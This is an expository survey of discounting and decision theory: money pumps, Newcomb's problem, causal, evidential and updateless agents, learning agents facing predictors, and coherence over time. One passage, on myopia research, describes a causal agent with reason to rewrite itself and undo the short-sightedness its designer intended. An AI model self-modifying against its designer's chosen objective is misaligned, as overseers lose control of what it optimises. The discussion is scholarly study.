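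The reason is that different links break at different rates. Ahmed compares a lump made of equal numbers of polonium and uranium atoms. The polonium decays quickly, so at first the lump loses its original atoms fast. Later nearly all the remaining atoms are uranium, and the losses slow down. In the same way, suppose a person called Alice loses half of her memories and a fifth of her character traits each day, and gives the two equal importance. Her connectedness to herself after $T$ days is

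$$\tfrac12\,(0.5)^T + \tfrac12\,(0.8)^T .$$

If she weights her future well-being by this number, a unit on day 2 is worth 0.68 units on day 1, while a unit on day 3 is worth 0.72 units on day 2, so her preferences are not stationary. The arithmetic is the same as for the two people who averaged their discount functions. Ahmed notes that it would also apply to a single mind that combined a patient system with an impatient one.

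If Alice discounts in the same way each day, a trader can profit from her. On Monday the trader offers her 10 more units on Thursday for 7 fewer on Wednesday. She accepts, because 10 units on Thursday are worth 7.16 on Wednesday to her. On Tuesday the trader offers her 6.9 more units on Wednesday for 10 fewer on Thursday. She accepts again, because the 10 units are now worth only 6.85 on Wednesday. Her Thursday total is unchanged, and she has lost 0.1 units on Wednesday. Even if she foresees on Monday that she will accept the second trade, she still accepts the first, because she prefers both trades to the second alone.

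Parfit also thought that continuity matters, meaning an unbroken chain of strong connections from each day to the next. Continuity either holds or doesn't, so including it is like adding to the lump a third substance that never decays, and the mixture's decay is still not exponential. Alice could instead weight each date by her confidence that the chain will still be unbroken. That might give exponential weights, but it would be discounting for uncertainty, and Parfit meant his suggestion to justify caring less even about a future one is sure to have.

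Ahmed considers two ways out. The first is that Alice could avoid the pump by growing more patient over time, as the survivor with an unknown risk of death does. (Ahmed calls this giving up "stationarity", his term for what is called time invariance here.) But nothing in Parfit's account explains why having lived longer should make her more patient if her connections fade as fast as before. The second is to object that nobody knows how fast their memories and traits fade. Ahmed replies that Alice only needs to know that some fade faster than others, which everybody knows.

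The mathematics is sound. The argument's weak point is its last step, the inference from being exploitable to being irrational, which Ahmed calls only plausible. A follower of Parfit is better placed than most to resist this step by comparing Alice on two days to two people, because on Parfit's view her connection to herself weakens from one day to the next.

### Do inconsistent choosers earn less?

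If inconsistency were harmful in practice, we would expect inconsistent people to do worse. Callender warns against reading too much into the best-known evidence, experiments in which children could have a larger treat if they waited for the experimenter to come back. The children didn't know how long they would have to wait, so giving up may have been a sensible response to uncertainty. The experiments also didn't measure discount functions.

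In *Inconsistency Pays?*, Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010) gave 881 people 40 choices between sooner and later payments and 32 choices between risky ones, then added up each person's expected earnings. Most people were time inconsistent, in patterns that hyperbolic discounting couldn't explain, and the inconsistent people earned substantially more. According to the abstract, as quoted in *Beware Consistency*, this was because most of the consistent people were consistently impatient or consistently risk-averse. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for social and economic background and for how much risk each person took.

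For example, suppose people choose between 6 sooner and 10 later twice, once with the 6 available immediately and once with both payments far off. Someone who always takes the earlier payment gets 12, someone who takes it only when it is immediate gets 16, and someone who always waits gets 20. Total earnings rise with patience, and someone who takes only the immediate 6 is more patient than someone who always takes the 6. But the person who earns 12 may be getting what they prefer, since an exponential discounter with $c = 1/2$ prefers the 6 both times. The experiment also had no trader offering to swap the payments back for a fee, so its results can't show how much an inconsistent person would lose to one.

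## An exponential discounter facing a predictor

An exponential agent keeps its plans when it chooses between dated rewards, so a trader cannot money-pump it like the agent with the 6 and the 10. Demski argues that it can still be inconsistent if somebody predicts its choices. The argument builds on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

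### One box or two

A transparent box contains 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box beside it contains either a million dollars or nothing. An agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor, who is nearly always right, has already forecast the choice and has put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

The argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed, so taking both brings $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor did. The argument for taking one is that nearly everyone who does so leaves with $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

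Under causal decision theory, an agent values an act by what it would cause. If the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability $q$, it expects $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ dollars from one-boxing and 1,000 more from two-boxing. This holds for every $q$, so a causal agent takes both boxes.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent values an act by the outcome it should expect on learning that it had chosen that act. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected amounts are 990,000 dollars for one-boxing and 11,000 dollars for two-boxing, so an evidential agent takes one box. It would do the same if the predictor were right any more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

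### Demski's spaced-out problems

Demski imagines an agent that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with long gaps between rounds. An agent that cares about later rounds has an ordinary reason to one-box, since a reputation for one-boxing leads to full boxes later. But if the gaps are long enough, discounting makes that reputation worth less than the $1,000 available today. The agent then takes both boxes every time, although Demski thinks it would gladly commit to taking one box in future rounds.

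Two sentences of Demski's essay appear to swap one-boxing and two-boxing. In the first, Demski describes an incentive to two-box for the sake of the future, but explains it by the value of a reputation for *one*-boxing. In the second, Demski predicts that a learning agent that sometimes acts at random will learn to one-box because its choices will seem independent of the predictions. If they seem independent, the agent should learn to two-box. The argument makes sense if the incentive is to one-box and the learning agent learns to two-box.

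Whether the agent wants to bind itself depends on how the predictor works. Suppose the agent follows causal decision theory, counts each dollar as one unit of reward, and discounts by a factor of 0.99 a day.

In the first version, the predictor copies the agent's last choice. One-boxing today costs 1,000 dollars and puts a million in the box next time. If the next problem is 687 days away, that million is worth 1,003 dollars today, so the agent one-boxes. At 688 days, it is worth 993 dollars, so the agent two-boxes.

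This agent does not want to bind its future choices. When it considers the next round from today, it again compares 1,000 dollars on one day with a million dollars 688 days later. The wait until that round reduces the present value of both amounts by the same factor, so it still prefers two-boxing. Over an endless series of rounds, leaving aside the contents of the first opaque box, always two-boxing is worth 1,001 dollars today and always one-boxing is worth 994.

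In the second version, the predictor ignores past choices. Shortly before each problem, it predicts the agent's choice from its policy, perhaps by inspecting its program. If the agent can bind itself today to one-box in a problem 688 days away, it will get a million dollars then instead of 1,000. The extra 999,000 dollars is worth about 992 dollars to the agent today. But if the agent has not bound itself by the time the problem arrives, the contents of the boxes are already fixed, and two-boxing gets it 1,000 dollars more than one-boxing.

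The agent wants to bind itself only in the second version, and discounting does not cause that wish. Before the predictor reads the policy, binding for a problem one day away is worth 989,010 dollars. An agent that did not discount would also want to bind itself, and would also two-box if unbound. Demski needs the long gaps only because a predictor may also learn from past choices, which could give the agent a reason to one-box for its reputation.

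Two months before the essay appeared, Demski and Kosoy argued about such a case in the comments on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy thought that the agent should two-box, because it prefers a gain now to a larger one later, and that it would also accept any commitment the predictor could see. Demski replied that this would make the agent's discounting "wrong" in the same way as hyperbolic discounting.

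Demski and Kosoy partly had different predictors in mind. Demski agreed with Kosoy about a predictor whose first guess is fixed and that learns only from later choices. But if the predictor is likely to be right from the first round, an agent disposed to one-box gets more money on that round too, so steep discounting cannot justify two-boxing.

### What the consistency theorem assumes

Under the theorem on proportional weights, an exponential agent will keep its plan in every environment. Demski's case does not contradict this, because the environments Lattimore and Hutter consider respond only to what has happened so far. The copying predictor fits this restriction, because the agent's last choice is part of that history. The policy-reading predictor violates it, since two agents with identical histories can find different amounts in the opaque box if they would act differently on reaching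 it.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this as a general difficulty for agents that are part of the world they act on. Traditional models put the agent outside its environment and assume a known function from its actions to their results. An agent inside the world may also affect others through what they know about how it reasons.

The timing of the reversal also shows that discounting does not cause it. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's policy on day 600 and the agent chooses on day 688. On day 599, being bound to one-box is worth about $408,000. On day 600, after the reading, a plan to two-box is worth $413 more than a plan to one-box. The preference reverses 88 days before the choice, when no reward has become immediate and the relative weights of all future days are unchanged. The agent with the 6 and the 10, by contrast, reverses because the 6 becomes immediate.

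Changing the discount function therefore won't generally solve the problem. Demski concludes that every generalized objective is short-sighted in this way. That is slightly too strong if the test of short-sightedness is whether the agent wants to bind itself. An agent that values only the next reward does not care on day 599 what it will find on day 688, so it has no reason to bind itself.

One can also describe the case so that the theorem does cover it. Suppose the agent can sign a contract on day 0 that forces it to one-box, and the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the agent has signed. The contents then depend only on what the agent has done. An exponential agent will sign if it can. If it cannot, it will find the opaque box empty and take both boxes, as it would have planned on day 0 for that situation, so under this description it never changes its mind.

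### Binding and choosing are different acts

A causal theorist can use this description to answer Demski. On day 0, the agent prefers signing to not signing, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. On day 688, it prefers two boxes to one, because leaving the 1,000 dollars behind would have no useful effect. Signing and taking one box are different acts with different effects, so the agent has not reversed a preference between the same two options.

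This is a good answer to the charge that the agent's preferences have changed, but a less satisfying one to the complaint that the unbound agent foreseeably ends up with 1,000 dollars when it could have had a million under another policy.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, infinite decisions, and binding*, argue that such a loss need not be a sign of irrationality. In their best-known example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple. Taking one more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. If she reasons like this every time, she loses Eden. If she could bind herself, she could take a large finite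 number of pieces and stop. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that binding can save "perfectly rational agents from sure losses".

Their defence relies on the principle that a disaster does not count against a decision rule if the rule leads to it only for agents that cannot bind themselves. This principle also seems to protect the two-boxer. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. It also seems to excuse the agent that takes the 6 three times and the agent that foresees both of a trader's offers and still accepts them, since both lose only because they cannot bind themselves. Anyone who uses the principle to defend two-boxing would therefore have to stop citing those losses as evidence against inconsistent discounting.

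The philosophers' reply that binding and choosing are different acts is weaker against an example in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2021). A seller offers two boxes at 1 dollar each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put 3 dollars in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

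At least one box must contain 3 dollars, since the seller cannot have predicted that the buyer would buy both. So the buyer must think one of the boxes has at least an even chance of containing the money. By causal reasoning, that box is worth at least 1.50 dollars, and the buyer pays 1 dollar for it. But the box the buyer chooses will contain the 3 dollars only a quarter of the time. On average, the buyer gets 75 cents back and loses 25 cents.

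Now suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A causal agent expects that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have avoided any loss by declining Monday's offer and then not buying a box on Tuesday.

The example involves no discounting, and the prediction is fixed before both decisions. The conflict arises because on Monday the agent forecasts its Tuesday choice, taking into account that the seller probably foresaw it, whereas on Tuesday it treats the choice as an intervention that leaves the boxes' contents unchanged. A defender of causal decision theory can object that the example needs a seller who remains accurate even when the buyer tries to be unpredictable. If the buyer chose by a coin toss that the seller could not foresee, the chosen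 box would contain the money at least half the time, and buying would be profitable. This objection protects only agents that can hide a coin toss from the seller, so the example still applies to agents whose choices are predictable.

### Evidential agents also want to bind themselves

In the original Newcomb's problem, evidential agents have no such conflict. They want to be one-boxers before the predictor acts, and they still take one box afterwards. But in other cases they do want to bind themselves. Ahmed defends evidential decision theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

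In one version of the problem, both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts a million dollars in the second only if she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Before the prediction, the agent would like to be bound to take only that box. Once it sees the million, its choice gives no further evidence about what is in the box. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000, so evidential and causal agents both take two.

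Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver will take someone stranded in the desert to town only if he predicts that they will pay him once they arrive. While stranded, the hitchhiker would like to be bound to pay, but in town the ride is over, and neither kind of agent has a reason to pay.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, an essay that develops Kosoy's approach, describes a case where the evidential agent does worse than the causal one. A house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation that would cost a million dollars. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict whether the owner will pay, sends a letter only if it will be true. The letter says that either there are no termites and the owner will pay 1,000 dollars, or there are termites and the owner will not pay.

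An evidential owner who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But an owner with this policy gets the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99 per cent of the time. The policy of paying costs 10,990 dollars on average, and the policy of refusing costs 10,000. Before any letter arrives, the evidential owner would therefore prefer to be bound to refuse. A causal owner would refuse without being bound, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

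The same essay covers counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 100 on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars. Once the coin has landed heads, neither a causal nor an evidential agent will pay.

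| Case | Better policy in advance | Causal agent's choice | Evidential agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take one box | takes both | takes one |
| Transparent boxes, second one full | take one box | takes both | takes both |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, after the ride | pay | refuses | refuses |
| Termite letter | refuse | refuses | pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | pay | refuses | refuses |

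In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent's preference reverses once the prediction is fixed. In most of the other cases, the evidential agent's preference reverses when it learns something, such as what is in the box or how the coin landed. Neither reversal requires an agent to value later rewards less.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

An agent can avoid all these conflicts by choosing a whole policy and following it even when a different act would look better. An agent using updateless decision theory, which AI researchers developed for such cases, follows the policy that would have been best given the beliefs it had before it learned anything about its situation. Without needing to bind itself first, it takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger.

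McClennen's resolute chooser is similar to an updateless agent, but it keeps only to a plan it has actually made. An updateless agent also follows the plan it *would* have made, which matters if a predictor acted before the agent had thought about the problem.

The philosopher Schwarz disputes this way of judging choices in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's related theory. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent, and in the transparent version one-boxers do better. Schwarz accepts that one-boxers mostly get $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,000, but still thinks two-boxing is rational. Anyone who wants only money and can see what is in both boxes is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both. In his view, one-boxers' greater wealth doesn't show that they chose well, because the predictor rewards people for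 being irrational.

The disagreement is about whether a theory of rational choice should evaluate acts or policies. If it evaluates acts, it should take the agent's situation as given, and two-boxing after seeing the million is hard to criticise. A theory that evaluates policies should also count how a policy affects which situations the agent meets. Evaluating policies seems clearly right for a designer who chooses an agent's program before any predictor has read it, because the designer's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

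Choosing a policy also requires choosing which date's point of view to judge it from. Exponential weights make this easier, because the agent weighs future rewards against each other in the same way on every date. But its beliefs still change, so a policy that looks best on day 0 may depend on a mistake the agent will discover by day 10. In the exchange with Kosoy, Demski worried that an agent able to precommit would make foolish commitments before it had learned enough, and would suffer from them forever. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire after some finite time, but Demski hoped for a solution without an arbitrary time limit.

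Updateless choice also has an unsolved technical problem. *Partial Agency* treats updatelessness as an ideal that nobody knows how to reach fully when an agent is uncertain about the results of its own calculations. Finnveden notes that it is unclear how a formal theory should handle what would have happened if a fixed computation had given a different answer.

A designer may also want an agent that does not choose in this way. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes 10 points from it in the next. The designer wants a short-sighted agent that always presses. Such an agent scores −9 in a typical episode, while one that never presses scores 0. An agent that cares only about the current episode might reason that its earlier self thought as it does now, so if it refrains, its earlier self probably refrained too. It would then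 stop pressing, even though its objective gives later episodes no weight.

The essay therefore considers giving agents a "dumb decision theory", under which they would always two-box and never cooperate with copies of themselves. Causal decision theory meets most of the requirements but fails one, because a causal agent that expects to meet predictors has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that one-boxes. The agent in Demski's case has the same reason to bind itself, and doing so would undo the short-sightedness that the designer wanted.

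### What learning agents do

All these arguments assume that the agent already knows how the predictor works. Kosoy thinks decision theorists are wrong to separate what an agent should do from how it could have learned about its situation. If an agent meets Newcomb's problem repeatedly and finds a million dollars whenever it takes one box, it will learn to take one box. In its model of the world, taking one box makes the money appear, whatever the physical causes are.

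This depends on the predictor foreseeing each individual choice. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied predictors that know only the probabilities of an agent's choices. They considered agents that keep an estimate of each action's reward and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. In their version of the problem, one-boxing earns a reward of 10 if the predictor expects it and 0 otherwise, and two-boxing always earns 5 more than one-boxing would.

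Suppose such an agent takes one box almost every time. The predictor almost always fills that box, so one-boxing yields about 10. Occasionally the agent experiments with two-boxing, which the predictor does not foresee, and gets 15. The agent's estimate for two-boxing rises, and it starts taking both boxes. The predictor then stops filling the box, so two-boxing yields only 5. But one-boxing now yields 0, so the agent has no reason to go back.

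Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent keeps experimenting and settles on a policy, every action it continues to take must be the best one given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. In this problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the agent can settle only on two-boxing, which yields 5, although always one-boxing would yield 10. An agent that stops experimenting can stay with one-boxing, because it never discovers that two-boxing would yield 15. This supports Demski's remark about random exploration, once the swapped terms are corrected.

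Some learners never settle on a policy. In a case called Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities and survives only if Death, who knows its policy, has gone to the other one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't do that, so it keeps changing its policy.

These failures do not come from discounting either, because the problems have only one step and the agents ignore later rounds. Bell and colleagues expect similar situations to be common in practice. If other drivers know that a type of self-driving car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often. An experiment in which the car drove carefully on randomly chosen days would miss this drawback, because other drivers would not know which days those were.

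Agents that evaluate whole policies can do better. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares policies by their worst-case expected reward. With 1 in the transparent box and a possible 10 in the other, the agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55, which is where $10\alpha$ exceeds $1 + 10(1-\alpha)$. But the agent was given all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to learn anything in this test. The result shows that an agent can be programmed to choose between policies, but not that it would discover the predictor by itself.

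*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* addresses learning more directly. The agent considers hypotheses that each include a predicted policy, and it prepares for the worst of them. If its action contradicts the prediction, that course of events counts as impossible and carries no loss. The worst case in Newcomb's problem is therefore one in which the prediction is correct, so a one-boxer finds the box full and a two-boxer finds it empty. An agent that has this model among its hypotheses must learn to one-box to do nearly as well as possible over many rounds.

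The method works only if the agent's mistakes have consequences it can observe. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one only for agents that would take it alone on seeing it full. An agent that would take both never sees the second box full. Its policy differs from the best one only in a situation that never arises, so it can't learn of the mistake from experience. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by accident, the agent reaches that situation, and over enough rounds the best policy in the model is to take only the second box when it is full.

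Kosoy and Demski also discussed a predictor that reads the agent's program but has much less computing power than the agent. Demski suggested that the agent could decide early in its deliberation, while its reasoning was still simple enough for the predictor to follow. Kosoy objected that a stronger agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that it could, but had no reason to. Kosoy then sketched how an agent might learn to make itself predictable, because it gets the better outcome when it cooperates and avoids calculations too large for the predictor to reproduce.

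### The limit of ever weaker discounting

Kosoy suggests judging agents by how they behave as the discount factor $c$ approaches 1. If a learning agent starts out ignorant and discounts steeply, the rewards that matter to it will be over before it has learned much. Kosoy also sees little point in asking how well a steep discounter does in the very distant future, since the agent hardly cares about that future. Demski's essay mentions the limit $c \to 1$ as one way to define a fully far-sighted agent.

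The table shows what weaker discounting changes in Newcomb's problem.

| Daily factor $c$ | Longest gap at which one-boxing pays, with a copying predictor | Value today of binding for a problem 688 days away, with a policy-reading predictor | Gain from two-boxing on the day, with a policy-reading predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 687 days | 992 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| 0.999 | 6,904 days | 502,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
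| 0.9999 | 69,074 days | 933,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| 1 | no limit | 999,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

With a copying predictor, an agent with $c$ close enough to 1 will take one box to keep its reputation, however long the gap between problems. With a policy-reading predictor, weaker discounting gives the agent more to gain from binding itself in advance, but it does not stop a causal agent from taking both boxes when it has to choose.

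Demski points out that reputation also gives an agent no reason to one-box in its last Newcomb's problem, however patient it is, because there is no later round to benefit. If the predictor foresees this, the last box will be empty whatever the agent does in the round before, so one-boxing in that round gains nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This does not happen if the predictor only copies the agent's previous choice, because one-boxing in the second-last round still fills the last box.

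The limit has mathematical problems too, because undiscounted totals over an endless future can be infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply the discounted sum by $1-c$, which turns it into a weighted average of the rewards:

$$(1-c)\sum_{i \ge 0} c^{\,i} r_i .$$

As $c$ approaches 1, this approaches the long-run average reward per day, if that average exists. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses an average of this kind. The paper states that if an agent's policies become optimal in its model as $c$ approaches 1, they also become optimal for the original problem, provided that the agent's mistakes show up in what it can experience.

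But rewards in any finite period don't affect an average over an endless future. An agent that throws away every reward for its first million days can have the same long-run average as one that wastes nothing. Some series of rewards also have no long-run average. If an agent receives 1 a day for one day, 0 for two days, 1 for four days, 0 for eight days, and so on, its average to date keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. The weighted average doesn't settle either as $c$ approaches 1.

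Even when the values converge, the limit of the best plans may not be a good plan. In Lattimore and Hutter's stopping problem, the exponential agent stops at step 3 with $c = 0.9$ and at step 31 with $c = 0.999$. As $c$ approaches 1, the agent stops later and gets a larger reward, but the limit of these plans is never to stop, which earns nothing.

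## What a coherent preference over time would require

An exponential agent keeps its plans about dated rewards, but if it reasons causally it still wants to bind itself before a predictor reads its policy. Whether such an agent counts as coherent depends on what coherence over time demands. The arguments so far have relied on five requirements, which run roughly from weak to strong:

1. Coherence at each date: on any one day, the agent can rank all its options without going in a circle.
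2. A correct forecast: the agent knows what it will choose later.
3. A shared ranking: the agent ranks whole histories of rewards in the same way on every date.
4. A shared ranking that ignores the calendar: in addition, the agent compares rewards only by their size, order and spacing.
5. Approval: on every date, the agent approves of its whole policy and has no wish to bind itself to another.

### What each requirement excludes

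Coherence at each date excludes very little. Any family of weights satisfies it, even that of the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. Hedden holds that rationality concerns single times, so he doesn't require preferences at different dates to fit together. Greene thinks that anyone unwilling to criticise the content of preferences should also require only coherence at each date.

Groups can fail even this requirement, for example when three people with discount factors of 1, 1/2 and 0 vote on a shared plan.

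| Plan | Value with $c = 1$ | Value with $c = 1/2$ | Value with $c = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 today | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: 1 today and 9 tomorrow | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| C: 2 today and 9 the day after tomorrow | 11 | 4.25 | 2 |

Two of three voters prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, found that voting produces such cycles when people who differ in patience choose a common plan.

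The requirement of a correct forecast excludes naive agents and admits sophisticated ones. It concerns an agent's beliefs, so an agent can meet it with any set of weights. Strotz's consistent planner meets it by design. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) give conditions on preferences among decision problems that would let an observer recognise such a planner. For example, the agent with the 6 and the 10, if sophisticated, would rather face a problem that contains only the 10 than one that contains both rewards. They also find that Strotz's theory may not be well defined when a problem contains infinitely many choices, and they propose an approximation that no observation could distinguish from it.

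A shared ranking is a much stronger demand. The usual reference, economist Peter Hammond's 1976 paper on changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice, discusses a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but knows that after trying it they would continue. They therefore abstain, though they would try the drug if continuing were impossible. Removing the option to continue changes their choice from abstaining to trying the drug and stopping, and no single ranking of the three outcomes produces both choices.

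The sophisticated agent with $\beta = 1/2$ does the same thing. It takes 4 on day 0 when it could also wait for 6 on day 1 or 10 on day 2, but without the 6, it passes up the 4 and gets the 10. An agent can therefore forecast perfectly and still not act on any one ranking.

Its conduct may still look coherent in a narrow set of problems. In the saving example with logarithmic utility, both the naive and the sophisticated agent consumed 6, 4 and 2. An agent with permanent weights of 3, 2 and 1 on the three days would have done the same, and would still match them if prices changed. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives conditions under which this happens. Someone who saw only the agent's saving could not tell that it would have liked a contract for 6, 3 and 3.

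Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent that maximises a weighted sum of rewards will rank plans the same way every day only if the weights it gives to future days stay in the same proportions as time passes. An agent meets this condition if it plans up to a fixed last day, or if it discounts hyperbolically from day 0 and never restarts the curve. It doesn't if it restarts the curve each day or always plans a fixed number of days ahead. If the weights must also depend only on how far away a reward is, and not on the date, then only exponential weights qualify, including the case of no discounting. The main defence of this stricter standard is Callender's argument from temporal neutrality.

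If coherence requires an agent to approve of its whole policy, a causal agent with exponential discounting fails the requirement when it faces a predictor that reads its policy, because it prefers to one-box before the reading and to two-box afterwards. Anyone who keeps the requirement has to change how the agent evaluates policies, as updateless decision theory does. Schwarz would reject the requirement because he judges acts rather than policies.

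An agent can meet the approval requirement without meeting all the weaker ones. The forecaster that values only its next score is indifferent to what it will do later, so it never prefers another policy, even though it has no shared ranking.

### Caring about every later self

A shared ranking that ignores the calendar can conflict with something that looks harmless, which is concern for one's own future. The conflict appears in Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*. They distinguish the reward an agent receives on a day from its overall well-being that day, which also depends on how well its life will go afterwards. They then suppose that the agent cares about its well-being on every later day:

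$$U_t = r_t + \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma\,\alpha^k\, U_{t+k}, \qquad \gamma > 0,\quad 0 < \alpha < 1 .$$

Here $U_t$ is well-being on day $t$, $\alpha$ is the rate at which concern fades with distance, and $\gamma$ scales all concern for the future. Galperti and Strulovici interpret $\gamma$ as how vividly the agent imagines its future well-being.

To find the weights on rewards, write $S_t$ for the sum $\sum_{k\ge1}\alpha^k U_{t+k}$, so that $U_t = r_t + \gamma S_t$. Separating the first term of the sum from the rest gives

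$$S_t = \alpha\,(U_{t+1} + S_{t+1}) = \alpha\, r_{t+1} + \alpha(1+\gamma)\, S_{t+1} .$$

Now substitute the same expression for $S_{t+1}$, then for $S_{t+2}$, and so on. If $\alpha(1+\gamma)$ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the remainder shrinks to nothing, which leaves

$$U_t = r_t + \sum_{k \ge 1} \beta\,\delta^k\, r_{t+k}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}, \quad \delta = \alpha(1+\gamma) .$$

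These are quasi-hyperbolic weights. With $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\gamma = 1$, the weights on the next three days' rewards are 0.45, 0.405 and 0.3645, so $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$. The reward of day 2 affects today's well-being in two ways. It gets a weight of $0.45^2 = 0.2025$ because the agent cares directly about day 2, and another $0.45 \times 0.45 = 0.2025$ because it improves day 1's well-being. The reward of day 3 affects today's well-being in four ways, each with a weight of $0.45^3$, or about 0.091.

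The agent with the 6 and the 10 fits this pattern if $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 1$. (Its $\delta$ is then 1, which causes no trouble over a few days.) On day 1, taking the 6 gives it a well-being of 6, and waiting gives it 5. On day 0, it gives day 1's well-being a weight of 1/2 and day 2's a weight of 1/4. Waiting lowers day 1's well-being by 1, which subtracts 0.5 from day 0's total, and raises day 2's by 10, which adds 2.5. The agent on day 0 therefore favours waiting by 2, the same margin as in the earlier comparison of 5 with 3. On day 1 it switches to taking the 6 because the calculation no longer includes the direct concern for day 2 that it had on day 0.

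If the agent cares directly only about today's reward and the next day's well-being, then $U_t = r_t + c\,U_{t+1}$, and the weights are exponential. Galperti and Strulovici prove in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (2017) that an agent with the same preferences on every date is time consistent only if it cares directly about no well-being beyond the next day's. They apply this result to families. A grandmother who cares directly about her granddaughter wants her son to leave the girl more than he wants to, but in his position she would keep as much as he does. Under exponential weights, she would care about her granddaughter only because the girl's happiness affects her son's.

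#### Whether such concern is a mistake

Galperti and Strulovici think their result weakens the case for treating time inconsistency as irrational and for interfering in people's choices on that ground. It does reverse the common picture of the exponential agent as far-sighted and the quasi-hyperbolic one as neglecting its future. Even when concern for future well-being fades steeply, rewards may be discounted only mildly. The estimates they cite for people, $\beta = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.95$, imply $\gamma = 2.33$ and $\alpha = 0.285$. The weights on well-being over the next three periods are then 0.67, 0.19 and 0.05, while the weights on rewards are 0.67, 0.63 and 0.60.

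One objection is that the agent counts the 10 twice on day 0, once through day 1's well-being and once through day 2's. Whether this is a mistake depends on what $U_1$ measures. If day 1 goes better for the agent because a reward is coming, the two routes represent two separate goods. If $U_1$ only records how the agent will rank its options on day 1, the route through day 1 adds nothing of value. Galperti and Strulovici take well-being to include "purely mental satisfaction" from the future, which they distinguish from feelings such as excitement or anxiety. That is plausible for people, but less so for an artificial agent whose designer has stipulated that the rewards already measure how good each day is.

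The defence also covers only some inconsistent weights. The restarting hyperbola with $k = 1$ implies weights of 1/2, 1/12 and 1/24 on the agent's well-being one, two and three days ahead. All are positive, so concern for later selves could explain this agent too. The two-day sliding horizon implies weights of 1, −1 and 1, so the agent would have to count its own well-being two days ahead as bad, which is hard to present as concern.

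Nor does blameless concern justify acting on each day's preferences separately. When the choice between 6 and 10 comes three times, taking the 6 every time leaves the agent with lower well-being on every date. Suppose instead that one plan must serve all dates, and that the planner gives day $k$'s well-being a weight of $\alpha^k$. The derivation above shows what this total comes to:

$$U_0 + \sum_{k \ge 1} \alpha^k U_k = r_0 + (1+\gamma)\,S_0 = \sum_{k \ge 0} \delta^k r_k .$$

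The total has exponential weights, without the extra factor $\beta$. For the agent with rewards of 6 and 10, every reward has a weight of 1, so the agent should plan to wait. Galperti and Strulovici point out that economists often judge the welfare of quasi-hyperbolic people by setting $\beta$ to 1, and that this sum gives the practice a justification. So a designer could accept the agent's concern for all its later selves and still give it a consistent objective.

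The bias towards the present depends on leaving out concern for earlier generations. In *Future-biased intergenerational altruism*, Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017) study overlapping generations who care about the well-being of their immediate ancestors as well as their immediate descendants. They find a bias towards the future, with preference reversals that come from increasing impatience.

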